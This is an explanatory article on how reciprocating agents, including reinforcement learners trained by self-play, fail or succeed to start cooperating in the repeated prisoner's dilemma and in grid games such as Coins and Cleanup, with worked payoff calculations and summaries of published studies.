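# How Reciprocating Learning Agents Start to Cooperate When Each Waits for the Other

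## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity and learning by self-play

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. It is the best-known explanation of how self-interested parties can keep cooperating when no authority makes them. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tried to produce the same behaviour in artificial agents that learn by trial and error. The explanation is weakest on how cooperation starts. Two agents that each wait for the other to cooperate first will both keep defecting, even though either would reciprocate cooperation. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game in which this happens.

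### The game and its repetition

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs Axelrod (1984) used in *The Evolution of Cooperation* are still standard. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S).

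Defecting earns 2 points more against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector, so a self-interested player defects either way. Both players can work this out, so each ends up with 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. The definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), because otherwise the two could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

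Repeating the game helps only if the players do not know when it will end. In a known last round, both defect because their choices cannot affect later play. Knowing this, they also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod therefore let the game go on indefinitely and weighted later payoffs by a discount factor, a number below 1 that sets the value of each round relative to the one before. Discounting can represent impatience or the chance that the two never meet again. With a discount factor of 0.9, one point in every round adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Endless mutual defection, at 1 point per round, is therefore worth 10 to each player, and endless mutual cooperation, at 3 points per round, is worth 30.

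In a repeated game, a player can also use a conditional strategy, in which its cooperation depends on what the other player has done. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat earns a discounted total of 30. One who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14. One who alternates, starting with defection, earns 5 in every other round and nothing in between, for a total of about 26.3. Axelrod showed that these are the only two deviations that need checking. Because tit-for-tat remembers only one move, if neither of them beats steady cooperation, no other pattern does. With the standard payoffs, neither does when the discount factor is at least 2/3.

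Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. At a discount factor of 0.9, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect. Against a partner that never cooperates, cooperating earns 0 in a round where defecting would earn 1, and it doesn't raise later payoffs. Axelrod proved that always defecting is stable at every discount factor and for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, whereas tit-for-tat is stable only if players value future payoffs enough. Repetition lets players sustain existing cooperation, but it gives a player no reason to start cooperating with a partner that always defects.

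### Memory-one strategies and the first move

Strategies can be arbitrarily complex, but those that remember only one round are enough to show the problem. A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* lists the first-round probability, then the probabilities after the player receives R, S, T and P, in that order. In the table, the player's own move comes first in each pair.

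| Strategy | First round | After CC (R) | After CD (S) | After DC (T) | After DD (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Waiting tit-for-tat, also called suspicious tit-for-tat, defects first and then copies the other player's last move. It shares four of its five numbers with tit-for-tat and differs only in the first move, so the two reply to a partner in the same way. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* uses a shorter notation that describes a strategy by a pair, the chance of cooperating after the other player's C and the chance after the other's D, and specifies the first move separately. In this notation, both kinds of tit-for-tat are (1, 0).

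Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran. The first had fourteen entries from game theorists, plus a rule that moved at random, and every program played every other. The second had sixty-two entries, from people who knew the results of the first. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat to both and won both. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. Tit-for-tat is nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect. It is provocable, because it answers a defection with a defection, and forgiving, because it returns to cooperation once the other does. It is also clear, so a partner can recognise the pattern and adapt to it.

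Waiting tit-for-tat is as clear, provocable and forgiving as ordinary tit-for-tat, because those properties come from the copying rule, but it is not nice. A copier never breaks off mutual cooperation of its own accord, so whether it is nice depends on its opening move. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define niceness as "start by cooperating". When they extended this to agents that learn, they added that a reciprocating agent should not behave anti-socially at the start of *training*, or its partner may never discover cooperative behaviour. A learning agent can therefore cooperate first at two points, in the opening round of a game and early in training, and doing so at one does not guarantee doing so at the other.

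The four properties are more useful for describing strategies than for choosing one that will win. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across the different kinds of tournament. Axelrod had already proved a version of this: when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every partner. For example, the best reply to a partner that always defects is to defect from the start, but the best reply to a partner that cooperates only until the first defection is never to defect. The best first move therefore depends on the partner, and in the first round a player has no evidence about what kind of partner it has.

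### Agents that learn

People wrote the strategies in all of these examples, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find its own. It acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. Its policy is the rule it currently follows, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, or "state". A memory-one strategy is a small policy with five states, one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round and one for the first round, when there is no previous outcome.

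The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an agent whose policy is to cooperate, playing against tit-for-tat just after a round of mutual cooperation, the Q-value of C is 30. If it plays D once instead, it gets 5 now, 0 in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and 3 a round from then on, so the Q-value of D is 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Cooperation has the higher Q-value, but by less than 3 per cent, and a learning agent has to estimate both values from noisy experience.

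Exploration means sometimes taking an action other than the one that currently looks best. An agent that never explored would never find out what its untried actions lead to. Some algorithms pick an action at random a small fraction of the time. Others use a policy that gives every action some chance, then shifts more of the probability to fewer actions as training goes on.

Self-play means training an agent against a copy of itself or another agent of the same kind. It needs no human partner or ready-made opponent, and it has worked very well in purely competitive games such as Go. In a social dilemma, the partner's learning complicates training, because an action that earned a high reward early on may earn a low one later. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) lists this among the problems its agents face. The simplest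 kind of training ignores it. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes such training as a "selfish" schedule, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. An agent trained this way is a naive learner.

### Coins and Cleanup

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can cooperate by making a single choice. In most real cooperation, as Lerer and Peysakhovich put it, cooperating and defecting are sequences of choices, and an agent has to learn how to carry out either one before it can decide between them. Researchers study this in small grid worlds, two of which are common.

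Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins, a game in which a red player and a blue player move around a five-by-five board and collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means collecting only coins of one's own colour, and defecting means collecting coins of either colour. In the version included in *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library for training several agents together, two players who ignore colour have an expected reward of 0, because each coin earns its collector 1 point and, on average, half the coins take 2 points from the other player.

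Scores in Coins are hard to compare across papers. Lerer and Peysakhovich let a new coin appear only when the board is empty, while Eccles and colleagues let coins appear on any free square. Eccles and colleagues declined to compare their scores with the original ones because they had rebuilt the game. A count of behaviour is easier to interpret than a score. In *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measure cooperation in Coins by how many coins of its own colour each agent collects.

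The memory-one notation assumes that an agent remembers the previous round. In Coins, the board shows only where the players and coins are now, not who took which coin earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent that sees only the current board therefore cannot maintain cooperation, because it cannot reward its partner for earlier actions. It needs a memory, which it may learn or its designer may supply.

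In Hughes and colleagues' version of the game Cleanup, five players earn 1 point for each apple they collect in a field. Waste builds up in an aquifer (a river, in later descriptions) elsewhere on the map, which slows the growth of apples and, beyond a certain level, stops it. Players can clear the waste, but cleaning earns nothing and keeps them away from the apples. A player does better by staying in the field as long as somebody else cleans, but if everybody stays there, nobody earns anything. Players can also fine one another with a punishment beam. Each episode begins with the waste just past the level at which growth stops, so no apples grow until somebody cleans. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in their version by the number of water tiles that agents clean.

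A game like this is not obviously a social dilemma, so Hughes and colleagues tested whether it was. They prevented some agents from cleaning, gave the rest a small group reward to encourage it, and compared what cleaners and free-riders earned as the number of other cleaners changed. By their definition, everyone must do better under full cooperation than under full defection, and agents must have at least one of two motives to defect. These are greed, where exploiting cooperators earns more than joining them, and fear, where defecting among defectors earns more than being exploited by them. The prisoner's dilemma has both, since exploiting a cooperator earns 5 rather than 3 and defecting against a defector earns 1 rather than 0.

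For a learner, the two grid games differ most in timing. A player who takes the wrong coin in Coins immediately causes its partner a loss. In Cleanup, neglecting the water hurts the whole group, but only later, and an agent has to connect the loss to the neglect before it can learn anything from the loss.

### Two demands on any solution

A scheme for starting cooperation must succeed when an agent meets a copy of itself, and it must also be robust. Against an opponent that does not cooperate more when the agent does, a robust agent should earn at worst slightly less than it would under mutual defection, and it should not make defection profitable for that opponent. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, as the totals for the four strategies show at the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9.

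| Strategy | With a copy of itself | Against always-defect | What the defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| Waiting tit-for-tat | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat risks 1 point against a defector to gain 20 more with another tit-for-tat player. That looks like a very good trade to a person writing a strategy by hand for a game where nobody makes mistakes. But a learning agent has to discover such a policy through experience, and in a grid game, offering to cooperate may take many steps, at any of which the other agent can exploit it.

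Lerer and Peysakhovich measured how well agents met both demands in Coins. The first measure is the average total that an agent earns with a partner of its own type. The second is what it earns against a defector, minus what defectors earn against each other. Agents trained to maximise the two players' joint reward scored 68 on the first measure and −58 on the second. Agents trained selfishly scored 2 and 0. Partners of the cooperative agents could also gain by cheating, since a defector earned 109 points against one of them, where a cooperative partner would have earned 68.

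## Why two agents that wait for each other never begin

Two tit-for-tat players that each wait for the other to cooperate first will defect forever, because copying the other player determines every move except the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same gap for players so transparent that each can make its move depend on the other's present move. If both adopt the rule "imitate the other player", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and nothing determines which will happen. In the repeated game, each player copies the other's previous move instead, so the opening moves determine all the later ones.

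### Two copiers and their opening moves

After any round, a pair of players is in one of four states: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the first player's move written first. *Direct Reciprocity* treats the sequence of states as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. When each player only copies the other's last move, the two swap moves every round, which makes the chain very simple.

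| Current state | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation lasts forever, and so does mutual defection. If only one player cooperates, the two take turns cooperating forever. The textbook's method finds long-run payoffs from the strategies alone, without the first move. It does not apply here because it requires a chain that settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts, and this chain can stay in any of three patterns, depending on where it starts.

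Suppose each player opens with C with probability y, independently of the other. (This calculation and the ones that follow are worked examples at the standard payoffs, not published results.) Both open with C with probability y², both open with D with probability (1 − y)², and the remaining pairs, a share of 2y(1 − y), alternate. A player in an alternating pair gets 5 and 0 by turns, or 2.5 a round. The mean payoff per round is therefore

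3y² + 2.5 × 2y(1 − y) + (1 − y)² = 1 + 3y − y².

At y = 0.5, a quarter of pairs cooperate, a quarter deadlock and half alternate, and the mean payoff is 2.25. At y = 0.1, 81 per cent of pairs deadlock and the mean payoff falls to 1.29. At y = 0, every pair deadlocks and every player gets 1.

Mistakes would eventually end the deadlock. If each copier plays the wrong move with some small probability, the textbook's formula applies and gives each player a long-run cooperation rate of exactly one half, however rare the mistakes. The pair then spends a quarter of its time in each state, and its average payoff is again 2.25. But with a 1 per cent error rate, two deadlocked copiers play about 50 rounds on average before either slips, and at a discount factor of 0.9 a point earned 50 rounds later is worth about 0.5 per cent of a point now. Even then, a single slip only moves them from deadlock to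 alternation. Mistakes can also disrupt mutual cooperation. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that in a noisy environment two tit-for-tat players can easily fall into alternation, with no real hope of getting out.

An outside event that restrains both players at once works better, because it puts them straight into mutual cooperation (CC) without either having to go first. In the trenches of the First World War, heavy rain sometimes made attacks almost impossible and the two sides stopped shooting. In some places the restraint continued after the weather improved.

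### Why one cooperative move is not enough

If only one of the two copiers waits, the pair escapes deadlock but still fails to settle into cooperation.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Waiting tit-for-tat | D | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 2 each player copies the other's previous move, so the waiting player cooperates and the tit-for-tat player defects. They swap moves again in every later round, so one always defects while the other cooperates. The discounted totals are about 23.7 for the tit-for-tat player and 26.3 for the waiting player, both far better than the 10 of a deadlock but well short of 30.

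The tit-for-tat player would have fixed this by cooperating again in round 2. Both players would then have played C in that round, and copying each other would have kept them cooperating.

Slany and Kienreich built this repair into OmegaTitForTat, a program for competitions held in 2004 and 2005 (*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). It plays tit-for-tat but counts how often the partner's move changes from one round to the next. After three changes in a row, it cooperates twice. Against waiting tit-for-tat, it alternates between cooperating and defecting for five rounds, and both players cooperate from the sixth.

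Slany and Kienreich call the alternation a "deadlock", and their fix works only on that pattern. Their code resets the count to zero whenever the partner repeats its last move, so during mutual defection the count never rises and the program keeps copying D. Two copies of OmegaTitForTat never start in mutual defection because they open with C, but if both opened with D, they would keep defecting.

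### The game of leading or waiting

A leader cooperates in the first two rounds whatever happens, then copies the other player's previous move. A waiter plays waiting tit-for-tat. Two leaders cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. A leader paired with a waiter gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round, so its total is 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. The waiter gets 5 in the first round and the same 27 afterwards, for 32 in total. Two waiters get 10 each. The table gives the row player's total.

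| | Partner leads | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 30 | 27 |
| Wait | 32 | 10 |

Two agents that wait for each other are not in equilibrium, because either could raise its total from 10 to 27 by changing its own rule. A player facing an opponent that always defects cannot improve its total this way. The deadlock therefore differs from the older problem in David Hume's story of two farmers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's tomorrow, and neither helps the other because neither expects help in return. In a single exchange that expectation is right, since the farmer who is helped first gains nothing by returning the help, whereas an agent that waits would return it.

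Each player does best to lead if the other waits and to wait if the other leads, so exactly one player leads in each of the two equilibria without randomness. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes games with this order of payoffs (here 32 > 30 > 27 > 10) as snowdrift games. In a snowdrift game, both players prefer one-sided cooperation to mutual defection. The choice between leading and waiting is a snowdrift game even though the choice between C and D in any single round is still a prisoner's dilemma.

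In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. If the partner leads with probability x, leading earns 30x + 27(1 − x) = 27 + 3x, and waiting earns 32x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 22x. These payoffs are equal when 19x = 17, so each player leads with probability 17/19, or about 89 per cent. Both wait in only 4 of 361 pairings, about 1 per cent, and each player expects about 29.7 points.

Players lead more often in equilibrium when they value the future more. Waiting while the other player leads gains an extra T − R = 2 points at any discount factor, but the loss when both wait grows with the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.5, each player leads with probability 1/3, so both wait in 4 out of 9 pairings. At 0.99, the probability of leading is 197/199. Below 1/3, a player does worse by leading than by waiting, even against one who is certain to wait.

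By these numbers, patient players should very rarely deadlock, but the calculation assumes that each player knows the other is a reciprocator. Two waiters can't learn this while both wait, because each sees only defections, which is also what it would see from a player that always defects. Only an offer of cooperation can distinguish the two cases, and a player that makes this offer to a constant defector ends up with 8.1 points instead of 10.

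Even if both players know they are facing a reciprocator, they still have to settle who leads. This is a coordination problem, because each player's best choice depends on the other's and more than one pair of choices is stable. It is also a conflict, because each player gets 32 points if the other leads but 27 if it leads itself. If two identical agents follow the same deterministic rule and nothing distinguishes their positions, they will both lead or both wait, and neither outcome is an equilibrium. When McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs of self-interested learners in repeated snowdrift games, one player often ended up cooperating every round while the other defected, and the starting strategies and chance determined which player did which.

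Trust does not resolve this, because a player in the lead-or-wait game who is sure that its partner will lead does better by waiting. Enough trust on both sides would resolve it in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, because a hunter who is sure that the partner will join in does best by joining too.

### The patience that rewards waiting

An agent that cooperates from the start earns 30. Waiting earns about 26.3 against plain tit-for-tat and 32 against a leader, so of the two, only the leader gives its partner a reason to wait.

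Both effects come from the same decision in round 2, after the partner has opened with D. If the player cooperates again, a waiter moves into steady cooperation but keeps the 5 points from its opening defection without penalty. Retaliating imposes the penalty but misses the waiter's first cooperative move, so no strategy can both punish the defection and bring a waiter into cooperation in round 2.

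It can alternate for a while and then cooperate twice, as OmegaTitForTat does. The next table shows how the totals change with the length of the delay.

| Response to a waiter | Own total | Waiter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate again at once | 27 | 32 |
| Alternate, with mutual cooperation from round 6 (OmegaTitForTat) | 25.9 | 30.05 |
| Alternate, with mutual cooperation from round 8 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
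| Alternate forever (tit-for-tat) | 23.7 | 26.3 |

Against OmegaTitForTat, waiting is almost exactly as good as cooperating from the start. One more exchange of defections makes waiting the worse choice, and the pair still ends up cooperating. A player can therefore get a waiter to start cooperating and still discourage waiting, but the delay lowers the player's own score too. After a waiter opens with D, a player scores 27 by forgiving it immediately and 25.4 by holding out until round 8. The delay is worthwhile only if it changes how partners open, which it cannot do when a partner's opening is already fixed.

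The waiting strategy, known in the literature as suspicious tit-for-tat, goes back to an argument about this same weakness. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) disputed Axelrod's conclusion that reciprocity is secure once it is common. A pure strategy never randomises, and it is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can keep out any rare newcomer.

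Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, starts with a population of tit-for-tat players and adds a few who play tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Neither kind ever defects first, so they all cooperate and earn the same, and natural selection favors neither. Suppose mutation then keeps producing a few suspicious tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-two-tats draws them into cooperation, but tit-for-tat does not. At the standard payoffs, tit-for-two-tats earns 27 from each meeting with a suspicious player, compared with 23.7 for tit-for-tat, so the more tolerant strategy spreads.

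The rare third strategy separates two strategies that would otherwise do equally well. Boyd and Lorberbaum generalised the argument to every pure strategy, and Brembs gives the condition on the discount factor, which must exceed 1/3 at the standard payoffs. In the example, the lead-or-wait totals suggest that waiting spreads in turn as tolerant players become common, because a waiter then earns 32 in most of its meetings while tolerant players earn 30 from each other. According to Slany and Kienreich, suspicious tit-for-tat was a standard entry by the competitions of 2004 and 2005.

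Boyd's follow-up, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, found an exception. A pure strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history, including histories that only mistakes could produce. Always defecting meets this second condition, and so does a modified version of tit-for-tat. Plain copying does not, because after a round of mutual defection with another copier, a player who keeps copying earns 10, while one who cooperates twice before copying again earns 27.

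### Entering a population of defectors

An agent that waits for the other to cooperate first will at least cooperate in return, unlike one that always defects. Among players who always defect, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 points to their 10 and disappears. Axelrod (1981) proved in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists* that a small cluster of reciprocators can succeed where a single one cannot. He made the same argument that year with the biologist William Hamilton.

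Suppose the newcomers are a negligible share of the population but have a proportion p of their meetings with each other. A tit-for-tat newcomer then averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds the defectors' 10 when p is more than 1/21. This threshold rises to 1/5 at a discount factor of 0.5 and falls to 1/201 at 0.99. Newcomers this rare would almost never meet under random pairing, so they need some reason to meet more often than by chance, such as living near one another.

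Leaders need a larger cluster, because they give a defector two chances to exploit them. Their average is 30p + 8.1(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p is above about 8.7 per cent. Waiters earn 10 from defectors and 10 from each other, so a cluster of any size does only as well as the population it enters. Axelrod describes the successful newcomers as "discriminating", and an agent can tell a reciprocator from a defector only by cooperating at least once with a partner that has not yet cooperated.

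One player willing to go first is enough to change a population of waiters, so a cluster is unnecessary. The natives earn 10 from one another, while a single tit-for-tat newcomer earns 23.7 from them and a single leader earns 27. Before a newcomer arrives, this population looks just like one of unconditional defectors, because everyone in it defects in every round.

Defectors can't use clustering to invade an established population of tit-for-tat players. A defector earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 10 from each fellow defector, while tit-for-tat players earn 30 from one another, so defectors who arrive in a cluster do even worse than defectors who arrive alone.

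The newcomers in this argument already open with C, so the argument shows when that habit can spread, but not how anyone first acquires it. The argument also relies on averaging, since a reciprocator's losses to many defectors are small compared with its gains from the few partners who respond. A single pair has no such average, and if each player waits for the other to cooperate first, neither will ever make the offer that the other would have returned.

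## Why learning by self-play does not remove the deadlock

Unlike a fixed waiting strategy, a learning agent explores, so it eventually cooperates by accident. If its partner follows a fixed waiting strategy, the partner returns the cooperation and the learner soon discovers that cooperating increases its reward. If the partner is learning too, this may not happen, because early in training neither agent reciprocates yet. An accidental C then usually earns 0 and makes the agent more likely to defect.

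### When a trial of cooperation pays

Suppose two agents defect in every round, and one of them tries C once before going back to D. In that round it earns S instead of P, which costs it 1 point at the standard payoffs. If the partner answers with C in the next round, the agent earns T instead of P, a gain of 4 points that discounting reduces to 3.6. Let r be the amount by which the trial raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round. The trial pays when

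0.9 × r × (T − P) > P − S,

which at the standard payoffs means that r must exceed 1/3.6, or about 0.28.

Waiting tit-for-tat always answers, so r is 1 and a single trial against it gains 2.6 points. Against a constant defector, r is 0 and every trial loses a point. Patience barely lowers the threshold for r, which is still about 0.25 at a discount factor of 0.99. The threshold would fall to 1/18 if the agent knew how to reliably turn one answer into lasting mutual cooperation, because a successful trial would then be worth 27 points and a failed one 9. But an agent that has so far learned only to defect will defect again after the answer, so it faces the higher threshold.

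Learners do learn to cooperate with partners that play a fixed tit-for-tat strategy. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024), each Q-learner (an agent that chooses actions by their estimated long-term reward) played with its neighbours, some of whom used tit-for-tat. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbour preferred defection in every state, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state. Similarly, Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a selfish learner in the game Coins came to cooperate when it trained with a fixed tit-for-tat agent they had designed, whereas two selfish learners ended up taking every coin.

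The partner's response has to be fairly prompt and easy to see, though. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) paired a Q-learner with a fixed partner that was slow to forgive. Once the partner had started defecting, each cooperative move by the learner gave it only a 5 per cent chance of cooperating again. The learner could not see which state the partner was in. In one version, the payoff per round was 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, and a learner that always cooperated would have averaged about 1.75. The Q-learner averaged between 1.07 and 1.26 across all the learning speeds and exploration rates that Compte tried.

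### Why both agents must learn to reciprocate

With two learners, r depends on what the partner learns, and the partner will keep r high only if answering raises its score. Suppose agent A has tried C and gone back to D. If agent B now answers with C, it gives up 1 point in that round and gains overall only if A answers in turn. B therefore faces the same calculation as A did, and answering raises its score only if A's r exceeds 0.28. If A is still cooperating when B answers, B gives up T − R = 2 points instead, and the threshold rises to about 0.56.

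Neither agent gains by learning to reciprocate much ahead of the other. If both have an r of 0.1, each does better by cooperating less, which moves the pair further from the threshold.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derived an exact version of this for a game in which cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b. Each agent learns p and q, its chances of cooperating after the other's C and after the other's D, and its reciprocity is the difference, p − q. The agents learn by gradient ascent, changing p and q in whichever direction raises their own payoff fastest. Without discounting, the effect of raising either number is proportional to

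b × (the partner's reciprocity) − c,

so cooperating more pays only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. The agent's own reciprocity changes the size of the effect but never its direction.

Their formula also shows that, among near-constant defectors, an agent loses its willingness to go first much faster than its willingness to reciprocate. The agent almost never sees a C, so its response to one barely affects its payoff. It sees a D nearly every round, and cooperating after a D lowers its payoff each time. With c = 0.5 and an error rate of 0.001, the pressure on q (cooperating after a D) is −0.4995, about a thousand times as strong as the pressure of −0.0005 on p (cooperating after a C).

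In the simulations, every population passed through a stage where all the agents had cut q to its minimum while some still had a substantial p. An agent with a high p and a q near zero is a waiter. Selfish learning can therefore produce agents that deadlock, even when the population's starting strategies are spread evenly over the whole range.

When 2,500 agents all learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied, the slow learners still had a high p when q had collapsed everywhere, and the population recovered to generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. Random noise in the updates also let a population with equal rates recover, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. The pair is closer to ordinary self-play, which has no slower learners to preserve reciprocity.

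### How little evidence exploration supplies

If both agents normally defect but each cooperates at random in 5 per cent of rounds, exactly one agent cooperates in 9.5 per cent of rounds (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) and both cooperate in 0.25 per cent. When an agent cooperates, the other defects 19 times out of 20. An agent therefore earns an average of 0.15 points when it cooperates and 1.2 when it defects.

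More exploration makes mutual cooperation more frequent, but neither agent can learn from it that cooperation is reciprocated. A random C is as likely after the other agent's D as after its C, so r stays at 0 however much the two explore. If each agent plays a random C in 5 per cent of rounds, then about once in 8,000 rounds A will make an offer, B will play C in the next round and A will play C again in the round after that, all by chance, and nothing would identify the sequence as reciprocity.

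Compte measured how hard it is for two Q-learners to leave mutual defection. The payoffs were 2.5 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and −0.5 for cooperating with a defector. Both agents began with a slightly higher Q-value for defection than for cooperation. The table gives the chance that a pair left mutual defection within 10,000 rounds, and the pair's average payoff at the highest exploration rate.

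| Learning speed | 5% exploration | 10% exploration | 20% exploration | Average payoff at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Leaving the deadlock required the agents to try C at the same time, often enough to raise both agents' estimates of C. If only one tried it, its partner received 2.5 for defecting, which strengthened the partner's preference for D. Fast learning and frequent exploration made escape likely, but they also broke up cooperation soon after it formed, so the average payoff stayed close to 1. At the best setting, both agents cooperated in about 18 per cent of rounds.

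These Q-learners had no memory of earlier moves, so they could not follow a strategy like tit-for-tat. Agents of this type still cooperate sometimes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), memoryless Q-learners settled on mutual defection only when the gains from cooperating were small. When the gains were larger, they moved in and out of cooperation in irregular cycles. These cycles can't have been retaliation, because the agents had no memory of earlier defections.

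In other settings too, self-play often ends in deadlock, but not always. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps the outcomes for two Q-learners by learning rate and discount factor, and finds regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection. Starting values also matter. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), agents whose initial values came from training against a random partner moved from constant defection to a cooperative policy.

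### Self-play with a favourable first state

In an appendix to their work on Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether a better starting point is enough to remove the deadlock, using the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent had a memory-one policy. Every game began as though both players had just cooperated, so an agent playing tit-for-tat would have opened by cooperating. After each round the game had a 5 per cent chance of stopping, for an average length of 20 rounds.

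The agents learned with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that plays out whole games with the current probabilities and then makes the moves that preceded high totals more likely. The Adam optimiser set the size of the steps. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. A parameter w controlled the reward for defecting on a cooperator, and the exploited cooperator lost 1.5w, so no pair could earn a higher total than by cooperating throughout. Lerer and Peysakhovich varied w to see how strong the temptation to defect had to be before cooperation failed.

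Cooperation emerged reliably only when w was negative. C then yields a higher reward whatever the other player does, so the game is no longer a dilemma. In the real dilemmas, agents trained by self-play did not reliably learn to cooperate, although tit-for-tat and other policies that sustain cooperation were available to them.

The favourable start helps less than it appears to, because it sets only what the agents see in the first round of each game, not how they respond. If an untrained policy cooperates about half the time after every outcome, its r is 0, and the best reply is to defect. Playing against each other, both agents learn to defect before either learns to make its cooperation conditional.

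Lerer and Peysakhovich add that the evolutionary argument, in which clusters of reciprocators get cooperation started, does not help here because each learner has only one partner. The experiment is early and uses a basic algorithm, and it leaves open whether agents that reason about their partners would do better.

### Players that model each other

Taiji and Ikegami, in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998), studied agents that do reason about their partners. Each player trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, to predict the opponent's next move from the player's own moves. After every round, the player retrained the network, giving recent rounds more weight. It then tried every possible sequence of its own next ten moves against the predictions and chose the one with the highest score.

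This worked very well against fixed tit-for-tat. After 10 rounds of preset moves, the player had an accurate model of its opponent, and it then cooperated for at least 100 rounds.

Taiji and Ikegami next paired two such players after training each on 20 scripted rounds against tit-for-tat, so that each began with a model of the other as a reciprocator. They cooperated for a while, then defected more and more often in complicated patterns, and after 210 rounds both defected permanently. With smaller networks this took 90 rounds. A more sophisticated player, which modelled the opponent's model of itself, sometimes cooperated to teach the other to cooperate, but a pair of these players also ended in permanent defection.

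A player does best to defect if it predicts that its opponent will always cooperate or always defect. It has a reason to cooperate only if it predicts reciprocity, and that prediction was fragile. Each retraining changed the player's model slightly, which could lead the player to defect and give its opponent new evidence to fit. Neither model could represent an opponent that revised its strategy every round. Taiji and Ikegami report that pairs did settle into cooperation in related simulations where a player stopped learning once its model was nearly perfect. Some of those pairs cooperated because each player had misunderstood the other.

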